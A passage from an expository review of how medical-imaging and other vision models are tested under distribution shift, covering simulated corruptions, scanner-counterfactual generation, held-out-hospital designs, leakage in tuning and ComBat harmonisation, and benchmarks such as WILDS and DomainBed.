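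Mintun and colleagues recommend using separate sets of corruptions for development and for the final test, as with any other data. Their advice is still relevant because *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness.

### The reply from real blur and real drawings

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) replied to an earlier version of Taori's paper, arguing that robustness to simulated corruptions does carry over to real ones. They collected new datasets to support this, including one of 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that helped on the simulated corruptions of ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error.

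A second dataset, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered ResNet-50's error on it from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the model's error on ordinary photographs hardly changed. Pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data lowered the error on ImageNet-R by only 1 percentage point. Taori's team examined the same models in the final version of its paper and agreed that the augmentations produced substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-R.

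Hendrycks's team called the results "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which seems too strong. The blurry photographs test the effect of blur, which ImageNet-C already simulates. The team's other two datasets, which vary the camera, the place and the view, gave much less support for synthetic benchmarks. A network trained on Google StreetView pictures of North American shopfronts, taken with a new camera system, had the following error rates.

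| Test photographs | Standard training | With AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Same camera system and region | 27.2% | 26.6% |
| Older camera system | 28.6% | 28.0% |
| France | 56.7% | 55.4% |

The error was 1.4 points higher on images from the older camera, with or without AugMix. It roughly doubled on images from France, and none of the augmentations helped much. On clothing photographs with unfamiliar sizes, viewpoints and zoom, methods did better only to the extent that they also did better on familiar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method helped consistently and that developers should test several kinds of shift.

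Mintun's team suggests that the findings conflict because simulated variation resembles only some kinds of real variation. Simulated blur looks like real blur, and many augmentations disrupt natural texture, which drawings lack. But no corruption in ImageNet-C makes an American pharmacy look like a French one. If this explanation is right, the two sides disagreed largely because they had chosen different real datasets.

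### X-rays re-rendered as if from another scanner

If resemblance matters, a simulation of a particular scanner should predict failures on that scanner better than generic blur does. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, provide the most direct test of this in medical imaging. In the notation of the first section, scanner *s* turns a patient's anatomy *z* into the image m_s(z) plus noise. They try to keep *z* and replace *s*:

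1. Train a generator on images together with the recorded scanner and, for chest X-rays, the patient's sex. It learns to encode each image as a set of hidden variables and to rebuild the image from those variables and the recorded attributes.
2. Encode a test image using its true scanner.
3. Change the scanner attribute, keep the hidden variables, and rebuild the image.
4. Run the classifier on the new image and compare its answer with the original label.

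The generator, which does not require diagnoses, is causal in that it assumes scanner and sex each affect the image, with no other causal links between them.

#### Matched groups of real patients

The team trained three types of network to detect pneumonia, with three random seeds each, on chest X-rays from either Philips or IDC scanners. They then tested each network on real images from the other manufacturer. Patients at the new scanner might be older or sicker, so the team sampled them to match the original test group in age band and share with pneumonia. The simulated test sets had the same size and share of pneumonia cases as the real ones.

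The team compared each network's change in performance on simulated images with its change on real ones. They measured performance by average precision, which summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged patients who are really ill. They also ran five simple perturbations: gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur.

Further experiments changed the patients' recorded sex, or sex and scanner together. For mammography, the team trained networks to grade breast density on images from one scanner model and tested them on images from three others, measuring performance by AUC. In the table, *r* is the correlation between simulated and real changes, and "direction correct" is how often the two changes were both gains or both losses.

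| Change | *r*, generated images | *r*, best simple perturbation | Direction correct, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Chest X-ray, sex | 0.85 | About 0.47 | 83% |
| Chest X-ray, both | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography, scanner | 0.69 | Lower | 96% |

Generated images predicted real changes in performance far better than simple perturbations did. On chest X-rays, performance fell when networks switched to images from one manufacturer's scanners and rose when they switched to images from the other's. The generated images reproduced both changes, while the simple perturbations missed the rise and underestimated the fall.

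In mammography, the generated images underestimated how much performance would fall, especially on the Senograph 2000D. Their average error in predicting the change in AUC on that scanner was 0.031, compared with 0.033 for gamma correction. The simple perturbations predicted almost no loss, so the generated images probably failed to predict most of the actual loss. Their predictions were much closer on the Clearview scanner, with an error of 0.003 compared with 0.013 for the best simple perturbation.

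#### What the correlation of 0.93 measures

The correlation of 0.93 pools nine networks whose performance fell with nine whose performance rose. Two separate clusters produce a high correlation even if the simulation cannot rank the networks within either cluster. The team also reports Kendall's τ, which helps to check this. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Of the 153 pairs of networks, 81 have one network from each cluster. If a simulation ordered all 81 correctly and the rest at random, τ would average 81/153, or 0.53, which is slightly above the reported 0.49.

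The chest X-ray scanner experiment shows that the simulation can predict which change of scanner is harmful. It gives no clear sign that the simulation can predict which network will cope best, which is necessary for choosing between networks with equal ordinary scores. The experiment on patients' sex is more encouraging, because its τ of 0.70 is higher than the clusters alone could produce. Stammel and colleagues report the correlations only descriptively, because networks that share an architecture and test patients are not independent.

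The comparison also favours the generator. The team applied each simple perturbation at only one strength, and the networks had already trained with colour changes and blur. More importantly, the generator had learned from images taken on the new scanner, while the simple perturbations used no information about it. A fairer comparison would also use those images to design the simple perturbations, perhaps by matching their brightness and contrast.

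Like the learned image translation used for harmonisation, the generator could also treat differences between patients as differences between scanners. In the reference groups, about 6% of images from one manufacturer showed pneumonia, compared with 2% from the other, so the generator could have added or removed signs of disease when it changed an image's apparent scanner. The close match with real results suggests this was not a large problem, but the team leaves checks by radiologists to future work.

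#### A known scanner, not an unforeseen one

The method's main limit is that its generator was trained on images from the new scanner, even though the classifiers were not. The generator therefore cannot simulate X-rays from a scanner that nobody has collected images from, and the team does not claim that its results predict performance under arbitrary unseen conditions. The method suits a hospital that has many images from a new scanner but few confirmed diagnoses.

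*RadEdit* instead lets a user describe a change in words. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then edits the X-ray to match. Masks mark the areas to change and the areas to keep. Without them, the model may also alter things that tended to occur with the target in its training data, such as removing a chest tube along with the disease it treats. One test added diseases and medical devices to images of healthy lungs, then checked whether another model could still outline the lungs. An earlier method without masks moved the lung borders, which made the original outlines wrong. Using text removes the need to record every attribute, but someone still has to think of the change, and the diffusion model has to be able to generate it.

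### How far each simulation reaches

The simulations differ in how much a tester must already know about the variation.

| Simulation | What the tester must know or have | Variation it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption suite | A formula for the change | A known mechanism, at a few chosen strengths |
| Controlled photographs | The camera and its settings | A known mechanism, over the range of real hardware |
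| Withheld perturbations | Changes that developers did not train on | Causes new to the developer but not to the tester |
| Generated scanner images | Unlabelled images from the scanner | A new value of a known attribute, after someone has sampled it |
| Text-guided editing | A description of the change | A change that someone has thought of |

Withheld perturbations are the closest simulated substitute for a cause of variation that nobody anticipated, but they predict how a model will respond to that cause only if one of them happens to resemble it. Using a wide variety of perturbations makes a resemblance more likely. A developer can check for one only with images from the new source, and if those images have labels, it is better to test the model on them directly.

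## What testing on held-out sources can and cannot show

A developer without labelled images from a new hospital can hold back data from another source and test the model on that data. How well the result predicts performance at the new hospital depends on how the developer divides the data, whether anything from the held-out source influenced the model, and how many sources the developer uses.

### Five designs

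Suppose a developer has chest X-rays from five hospitals, with several images per patient.

1. **Random split.** The developer shuffles all the images and keeps 20% for testing. If a patient has four X-rays and one lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the others is in training is 1 − 0.2³, or over 99%. The model can then score well by recognising patients.
2. **Split by patient.** All of a patient's images go into the same part. A hospital marking that goes with the diagnosis still helps the model.
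3. **Leave-one-source-out.** The developer trains on four hospitals, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each hospital has been the test once. The five scores belong to five different models, none of them the final one. Hospitals in one collection may also share curators or labelling rules that the next hospital doesn't use.
4. **External validation.** The developer fixes the final model and tests it on data that another institution collected separately. If the score falls, the cause could be the scanner, the patients, the labels or all three.
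5. **Paired re-acquisition.** With the same patients or slides recorded on several devices, only the device can explain a change in the model's answer beyond the normal variation between repeat recordings.

| Design | Recognising patients | Site shortcuts | Effect of a new scanner | Effect of new patients or labelling rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Hidden | Hidden | Not tested | Not tested |
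| Split by patient | Revealed | Hidden | Not tested | Not tested |
| Leave-one-source-out | Revealed | Often revealed | Tested, but mixed with other effects | Tested if the sources differ in these |
| External validation | Revealed | Often revealed | Tested, but mixed with other effects | Tested, but mixed with other effects |
| Paired re-acquisition | Not tested | Revealed if the device causes them | Isolated | Not tested |

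Holding out a source can completely change the verdict on a model. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a review, lists a handwriting model with a balanced accuracy of about 82% in internal tests. When its developers held out one language at a time, that fell to between 38% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing between two classes. Several brain-imaging models in the same review did no worse on outside data than in internal tests.

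### How the held-out source leaks in

A source is only held out if no step before the test used it. It is easy to break this rule during preprocessing. For example, if a team fits ComBat to all five hospitals and then leaves one out, the correction already includes the test hospital's averages. That may be legitimate when the aim is to adapt a model to a hospital that has supplied unlabelled scans. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, treat this as a separate problem, domain adaptation, and reserve "domain generalization" for cases where the developer has no data from the new source.

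Tuning can also leak information from the held-out source into the model. A developer who trains twenty versions and keeps the one that does best at the held-out hospital has used that hospital's labels to build the model. A similar problem affects *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), which adjusts pathology models to be less sensitive to scanner and stain. The team used PathoROB, a benchmark of how strongly a model's embeddings reflect the medical centre, to decide when to stop training, and then reported large gains on PathoROB. Those gains probably overstate the improvement somewhat. The other benchmarks in the paper are better evidence because they were not used to choose models.

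Splitting data by its recorded source can fail to keep the sources separate. The same paper notes that in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection from more than 140 institutions, each site code stands for one institution and one cancer type. An institution that contributed samples of two cancer types has two codes, so a developer who splits by code could put the same hospital in both training and test data. The same objects can also appear in both. In the usual version of Rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned to different angles, every angle uses the same 1,000 digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regarded this as a leak and gave each angle its own digits.

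### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known test of this kind in radiology. The team used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. The team split the NIH and Mount Sinai data by patient and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUCs.

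| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of the team's five comparisons, a model scored clearly lower outside its training hospitals than inside them. The gap was largest for the model trained on both hospitals, which scored 0.931 at those hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana.

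Much of that gap comes from the 0.931 being too high. Ranking the pooled patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the other patients came from NIH. The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.733 and 0.805 when tested within each one, so it did no worse in Indiana. It also scored higher in Indiana than either model trained on one hospital. Pooling the hospitals seems to have improved the model but made its test score on the pooled patients misleading.

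A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

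To test whether the pneumonia models exploited this, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept overall prevalence at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
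| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The stronger the site–label association, the higher the model scored on pooled data and the lower it scored in Indiana. The rise in the pooled score is beyond doubt, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for the best and worst Indiana scores, 0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730, overlap considerably. With so few cases, the two comparisons with no clear drop in Indiana also do not establish that the models transferred well.

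Two further details limit what the external scores show. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present if a report mentioned it as a possibility, which was a looser standard than the one used elsewhere. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may therefore reflect different definitions of the disease. The team also used the labels in each test set to choose a threshold at which the model would catch 95% of cases. This doesn't affect the AUC, but it fixed the sensitivity on outside data at about 95% in advance. A hospital that kept the original threshold could have got a very different sensitivity.

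Zech and colleagues also found sources that nobody had listed. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department's with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored one department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). A team that treated Mount Sinai as one source and held it out whole would not have tested for differences between its departments.

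### How much models usually lose

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies of 86 algorithms, published between 2015 and early 2021. Of these algorithms, 81% did worse on external data than on internal data. If new hospitals made no difference, only about half would have done worse by chance, so algorithms clearly tend to do worse at new hospitals. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 49% of the algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 24%, so the typical loss was a little under 0.05. None of the study characteristics the reviewers examined was associated with the size of the loss, so a hospital has little basis for predicting how much worse a particular algorithm will do there.

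These figures cover only externally tested, published algorithms, and teams may be less willing to publish large drops in performance. A few algorithms performed better on external data, but Yu and colleagues advise caution about such results, which could come from leaked data or an unrepresentative test set. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, an older and broader review of papers from 2015 to 2019, found an average performance loss of 6% in 77 externally validated studies, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

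The newest general review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), is much smaller, with six studies from a search covering 2022 to mid-2025. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03, but only four of the six studies give an AUC for both settings. The review also has errors, such as a table entry that describes scans of the nasopharynx as a test for prostate cancer. Its most useful case is a neck-fracture detector that kept its sensitivity (85% and 86%) on older trauma patients while its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. A hospital could get a result like this even when the median fall in AUC across studies is small.

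Larger drops in performance appear in narrower fields. A meta-analysis of software that detects strokes on CT scans found a sensitivity of 91.2% in internal tests and 59.8% in external ones, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging (2025). But only three of the 38 studies had external data, so the two figures mostly describe different models.

The share of studies that include external tests varies widely by field. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found them in 18.8% of studies, and *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* in 11 of 40. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* counted 75.8%. The reviews' differing inclusion criteria probably explain part of this variation, and differing definitions may too. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use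 of the term "validation"*, found that medical imaging papers use the word in different senses. In machine learning, a "validation set" is normally the data used for tuning, while in medicine validation means testing the finished model. The term "external" also covers different kinds of test. Most of the brain-tumour studies counted as externally validated had trained a model on one public benchmark and tested it on another, and the brain-tumour review recommends labelling such tests separately from tests at working hospitals.

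### Camera traps and tissue slides in WILDS

The WILDS benchmark fixes the held-out sources in advance, so that every team faces the same test. *WILDS* treats all data as a mixture of sources,

P = Σ q_d P_d,

where P_d is the distribution of data from source *d* and q_d is its share. Some WILDS datasets change only the shares between training and testing, as a worst-case search over subgroups does. Others, including the two discussed here, test on sources whose share in training was zero.

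In the wildlife dataset, each source is a camera trap, a fixed camera that takes a picture when it detects heat or movement. The model classifies the animal as one of 182 species. The dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, with more than 200 cameras used for training and others kept for testing. The score is the macro F1, which averages the F1 over species so that a rare animal counts as much as a common one. New cameras differ in angle, light, vegetation and the mix of species that walk past, so a low score alone doesn't show whether the view or the mix of species caused the errors.

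Camelyon17, the exception to accuracy on the line, has 455,954 tissue patches from five hospitals, one of which supplies the test set. WILDS balances the patches so that half of those from each hospital show tumour, which removes the prevalence difference that distorted the pneumonia results. The wildlife score is an average over many new cameras, so it gives some indication of performance on a typical one. The Camelyon17 score describes performance at one hospital in detail, and choosing a different test hospital could have changed the ranking of methods.

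A third dataset in WILDS contains images of cells given 1,139 different treatments in 51 batches. Each training batch includes one sample of every treatment, so knowing the batch doesn't help predict the label. Hospitals can't assign diseases to scanners in this way, but laboratory scientists can often balance their batches, which prevents the problem that ruined the ovarian cancer data.

WILDS cannot show how often a new source lowers a model's performance. It includes a dataset only if performance fell substantially under the shift, and it leaves out several realistic shifts that did little harm, such as a change of location for a self-driving car's object recognition. A method's score on WILDS therefore measures how well it handles shifts already known to be damaging.

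### Ordinary training in DomainBed

Pooling data from several sources and ignoring where each example came from seems wasteful, so researchers have proposed many training methods that use the source labels. CORAL, for example, pushes a network's internal features toward the same averages and covariances at every source, and group DRO puts more weight on sources where the loss is high. The researchers who proposed a method usually reported that it beat ordinary training.

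Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that uneven tuning explained many of these wins. They built a common testbed, DomainBed, with nine methods, including ordinary training, and seven image datasets. For each dataset they hid one source, trained on the rest, and gave every method the same 20 random draws of its settings. They then repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. They concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best specialised methods. It also beat the best results they found in earlier papers:

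| Dataset | What differs between sources | Best earlier result | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs or sketches | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | Four photograph collections | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures or photographs | 65.5% | 67.5% |

The table is weaker evidence than the comparison inside the testbed, where all methods shared a network and a tuning budget. Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used ResNet-18, while DomainBed used the larger ResNet-50, so the network may account for some of the improvement in the table.

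The study's more lasting contribution may be its treatment of model selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method with no rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. A developer without data from the new source can score each candidate on held-out data from the training sources, which assumes that the new source resembles them. Another option is to leave out one training source at a time and pick the settings with the best average score on the missing source, which assumes that old and new sources are draws from one larger population. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried choosing settings on the test source itself, but only as a reference, and they do not accept this as a valid benchmark.

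The choice of tuning data matters most where shortcuts are strong. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that model versions with high accuracy on held-out data from the training sources often did badly on the test source, and attributes this to shortcuts present in both the training and the tuning data. Leaving out one training source at a time for tuning should help if the shortcut differs between those sources.

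Both benchmarks' datasets are still in use, though not always for their original purpose. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) tests calibration on the camera traps, the satellite images and Camelyon17. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the camera traps to test conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels that should contain the right one at a stated rate. Scores from different papers are not always comparable. The calibration paper follows the official WILDS splits but lists 323,847 camera-trap photographs, about 120,000 more than *WILDS* does. A more serious problem, according to Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), is that in many standard benchmarks the shortcuts still mostly work on the test data. Ordinary training could match specialised methods on such data because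 there was little for those methods to fix. The DomainBed result is therefore good evidence that new methods should be compared with a well-tuned baseline, but weaker evidence that source labels are useless to a developer facing a strong site–label association.

### Why a few sites say little about the next

Suppose a developer leaves out five hospitals in turn and gets AUCs of 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.86 and 0.70. The average is 0.85, with a standard deviation *s* of 0.086. If scores at different hospitals follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for one more hospital is

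mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k),

where k is the number of hospitals and *t*, from Student's distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, is 2.78. The interval runs from 0.59 to 1.11. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the normal approximation is plainly crude here. Doing the same calculation on the log-odds of the AUC keeps the result in bounds and gives 0.51 to 0.97, which is nearly everything from guesswork to excellence.

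Papers more often report a confidence interval for the average, which here is 0.74 to 0.96. That interval describes average performance across hospitals, but a buyer needs to predict performance at one particular hospital. Stopping after the first four hospitals would have been worse, because the prediction interval would have been 0.81 to 0.97, and the fifth hospital's 0.70 is far below that range.

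A simpler argument does not assume a normal distribution. If the five tested hospitals and the next one are interchangeable draws from one population, each of the six is equally likely to be the one where the model does worst, so the chance that it does worse at the next hospital than at all five tested is one in six. To reduce that chance to 5%, a developer would have to test the model at 19 hospitals. These figures are optimistic if the tested hospitals are all research centres and the next one is not.

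For these reasons, a developer should publish every site's score and report the worst site and the spread alongside the average. *TRIAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for assessing clinical AI, likewise calls for results by site as well as a pooled figure. The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition to outline brain tumours on MRI scans, evaluated algorithms on patients from 32 institutions, an unusually large number. Its 2025 report found that the algorithms transferred well on average, but the worst cases revealed failures specific to certain data. A benchmark with two or three test hospitals could easily have missed those failures, and an average over all 32 institutions would have hidden them.

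Some WILDS scores also focus on the sources where a model does poorly. For satellite images, WILDS uses only the accuracy in the worst region. In one example from the paper, a model is 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa. For product reviews, which come from thousands of reviewers, WILDS uses the accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers.

The worst score can make a model look less accurate than it is, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be low partly by chance. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time at each of ten hospitals, and each hospital tests it on 100 patients. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 79.5%, purely by chance. A developer who tests at more hospitals will also tend to find a lower worst score than one who tests at fewer. Publishing the number of patients and a confidence interval for each hospital lets readers allow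 for both effects.

### Separating the scanner from the patients

A low score at a held-out hospital does not show whether the scanner or the patients are responsible. Matching is the cheapest way to tell the two apart. Suppose a model is right for 90% of younger patients and 80% of older ones at hospital A, where the two groups are equal in size, so its accuracy is 85%. At hospital B only a fifth of patients are young, and accuracy is 77%. If age were the only difference, accuracy at B would be

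0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 80% = 82%.

Age therefore explains 3 of the 8 points lost, and 5 remain. Dividing patients by diagnosis as well as age removes the effect of prevalence in the same way. A team can also do this by sampling, as Stammel and colleagues did with chest X-rays.

The scanner may not have caused the remaining 5 points. Hospital B's patients may be sicker in ways that nobody recorded. Matching on the diagnosis also assumes that the diagnosis means the same thing at both hospitals, which was doubtful at Mount Sinai. Matching discards data too. Dividing Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases by age and sex would leave a handful in each group.

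Paired re-acquisition avoids these problems because each patient or slide is its own match, as in the studies that sent volunteers between scanners to check ComBat. It also needs fewer cases. Suppose a laboratory scans 1,000 slides on two machines. The model is right on 90% of the scans from the first machine and 87% from the second, with 40 slides right only on the first and 10 right only on the second. The standard error of the 3-point difference is 0.7 points. With 1,000 different slides on each machine, it would be 1.4 points, and an unpaired test would need about four times as many slides per machine to be as precise as the paired one.

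The PLISM collection applies this to pathology on a larger scale. Its makers took thin slices of a block containing 46 types of human tissue, stained them with haematoxylin and eosin under 13 protocols, and scanned each on seven slide scanners, producing one image for each of the 91 combinations. The 2026 work on fine-tuning pathology models uses a version in which 16,278 positions line up across all 91 images, so a researcher can compare a model's outputs for the same spot under any two conditions.

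Because stain and scanner vary independently, holding back some of each lets their effects be measured separately. The fine-tuning team trained on ten stains and five scanners, or 50 combinations. The other 41 combinations include 20 with a new scanner and a familiar stain, 15 with a new stain and a familiar scanner, and 6 with both new. But the same tissue positions appear in training and testing, so the test covers new equipment and laboratory methods but not new tissue.

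The images are paired exactly across scanners but only approximately across stains. All seven scanners recorded the same physical slice, but each stain needed its own slice, and neighbouring slices do not contain exactly the same cells. In one test, a model had to find the matching spot among 256 candidates. Before fine-tuning, seven models succeeded 75% to 98% of the time across scanners and 56% to 83% across stains. Part of that difference may come from differences in the tissue rather than the stains.

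PLISM also has no variety of hospitals, patients or diagnostic habits, so a model could give identical answers on all 91 images and still fail at another hospital. Those identical answers could also all be wrong, so accuracy on real patients needs a separate test. Paired images are hard to get for X-rays and CT, because scanning a patient on seven machines would mean seven doses of radiation, whereas a glass slide can be scanned repeatedly.

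## Whether harmonisation helps a model that must make predictions

Most of the evidence for ComBat comes from studies that compare groups whose diagnoses are already known. A predictive model has to work on patients without a diagnosis, and in its training data, diagnosis is often associated with site. When it is, ComBat can remove the signs of disease that the model needs. The usual way to preserve them requires each patient's diagnosis, which is unknown when the model is used.

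### Erasing the disease or using the answer

Suppose hospitals A and B have identical scanners and scan equal numbers of people. The cortex averages 2.5 mm thick in healthy people and 2.3 mm in patients. Nine in ten people scanned at A are patients, compared with one in ten at B, so the average across everyone scanned is 2.32 mm at A and 2.48 mm at B. If ComBat isn't given each person's diagnosis, it treats this 0.16 mm gap as a scanner effect. It adds 0.08 mm to every reading at A and subtracts 0.08 mm from every reading at B, which shrinks the average difference between patients and healthy people from 0.20 mm to 0.07 mm.

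If the researchers list the diagnosis among the attributes to preserve, ComBat compares patients with healthy people inside each hospital, finds the true difference of 0.20 mm, and leaves the data alone. *DPABI harmonization*, which describes a brain-imaging toolbox, recommends entering variables of interest in this way so that their effects stand out in later analyses. That can make sense when comparing groups, but ComBat then needs each person's diagnosis to adjust that person's scan. It follows from ComBat's formula that changing the recorded diagnosis from healthy to ill changes the adjusted reading by

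β(1 − 1/δ),

where β is the effect of the disease and δ is the site's spread relative to the typical one. If β is −0.2 mm and δ is 1.25, the adjusted reading is 0.04 mm lower purely because someone entered "ill". A model tested on such readings has received a hint about the answer, which is a form of data leakage. A new patient has no diagnosis to enter.

Serra, Mainas and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification*, estimated the site effects from healthy people only and then adjusted everyone, which avoided the need for test diagnoses. In the example above, healthy people average 2.5 mm at both hospitals, so this approach would correctly change nothing. It requires enough healthy people at every site and assumes that a scanner distorts healthy and diseased brains in the same way.

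### Five schemes on the same data

Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, compared five ways of preparing data for a predictive model, using the ComBat-GAM software:

1. Pool the data without harmonising them.
2. Fit ComBat to all the data, preserving the label, and only then split them into training and test sets.
3. Fit ComBat to the training data, preserving the label, and use the true test labels to adjust the test data.
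4. Fit ComBat to the training data without preserving the label.
5. Use PrettYharmonize, the team's own method, which tries out possible labels for each test case.

The team ran every scheme with and without a site–label association. To create the association for age, they took equal numbers of healthy people from four collections of brain scans, with ages 19 to 26 in the first, 27 to 40 in the second, 41 to 60 in the third and 61 to 79 in the fourth. For sex, one collection was 95% women and the other 5%. For dementia or mild cognitive impairment, one site had 100 patients and 10 healthy people, and the other had the reverse. The last task was to predict from blood tests which patients with sepsis would die in hospital. For this, the team kept all the patients who died and one survivor from each of ten sites, and all the survivors and one patient who died from each of another ten.

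The table gives the results with the association. The bottom row, calculated from the make-up of each site, shows the score of a rule that predicts from each person's site alone, without the scans or blood tests.

| Scheme | Age, mean error in years | Sex, AUC | Dementia or impairment, AUC | Death from sepsis, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unharmonised | 6.20 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Fitted to all data, label preserved | 3.82 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
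| Fitted to training data, test labels used | 4.28 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Fitted to training data, label not preserved | 15.93 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| PrettYharmonize | 4.12 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Site alone | About 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

ComBat without the label made the predictions much worse. The model behaved as if it were giving everyone the same average age, and its error of 15.93 years is about what that would produce.

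Without the association, the choice of scheme hardly mattered. The error in predicted age was 6.0 to 6.3 years under all five schemes. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.92 for sex, 0.71 for dementia or impairment, and 0.69 to 0.72 for sepsis. Harmonisation did no harm here, even without the label, but it did not clearly improve the predictions. Nieto and colleagues suggest that removing the site effects did not reduce the noise enough to do so, and accept that other data might give a different result.

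Harmonisation therefore improved scores only where the site strongly predicted the target. The two schemes that used test labels cut the error in age to about 4 years, but guessing the average age of each collection is at least as accurate and needs no brain scan. Nieto and colleagues attribute these gains to leakage. They also point out that models trained on unharmonised data scored higher when site and target were associated, because they could exploit site effects. PrettYharmonize shows the same pattern on sepsis, with an AUC of 0.86 with the association and 0.71 without it. This comparison is rough because the two versions of each task contain different people, but it raises the question of whether PrettYharmonize also benefits from site information.

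### How PrettYharmonize tries each label

PrettYharmonize never sees the true label of a test case. It works as follows:

1. Fit ComBat to part of the training data, preserving the true labels, and train a first model on the harmonised result.
2. Take the rest of the training data and harmonise each case several times, pretending each time that it has a different label. Record the first model's prediction for each version.
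3. Train a second model to work out the true label from this set of predictions.
4. Treat a new case in the same way, and let the second model give the final answer.

When there are two possible diagnoses, the method runs each case through ComBat twice, once for each. For age, it tries a series of values across the possible range. It produces a prediction rather than a harmonised dataset, so researchers cannot use its output to compare groups.

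Nieto and colleagues expect a correct guess to preserve the biological signal and a wrong one to remove it, which would leave a difference that the second model can detect. But by the formula above, changing the pretended diagnosis moves a reading by β(1 − 1/δ), which depends on the site and the feature but not on the patient. If the first model is linear, as it was for age and sex, the gap between its two predictions is the same for everyone at a site. The second model can therefore learn little from the gap except which site a patient came from, which helps it predict the label when site and label are strongly associated.

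Simulated data provide some evidence against this explanation. Nieto and colleagues used an existing benchmark of eight datasets, each with about 1,000 simulated people from eight sites and 18 brain measurements. In four datasets, the measurements had a real link with the label and no site effects. In the other four, only site effects linked the measurements to the label, so a model that does not exploit site effects should score 50%. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two labels.

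| Simulated data | Random forest, unharmonised | PrettYharmonize |
|---|---|---|
| Real signal, no site effects (four datasets) | 72–83% | 71–83% |
| Site effects, no real signal (four datasets) | 75–83% | 52–59% |

PrettYharmonize removed most of the false signal and almost none of the real one. It did worst, at 56% and 59%, on the two datasets where the site effects were nonlinear. Results were similar with three other first models, one of them linear. Hospital data usually combine a real signal with site effects, but none of the eight datasets did.

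#### No test at an unseen site

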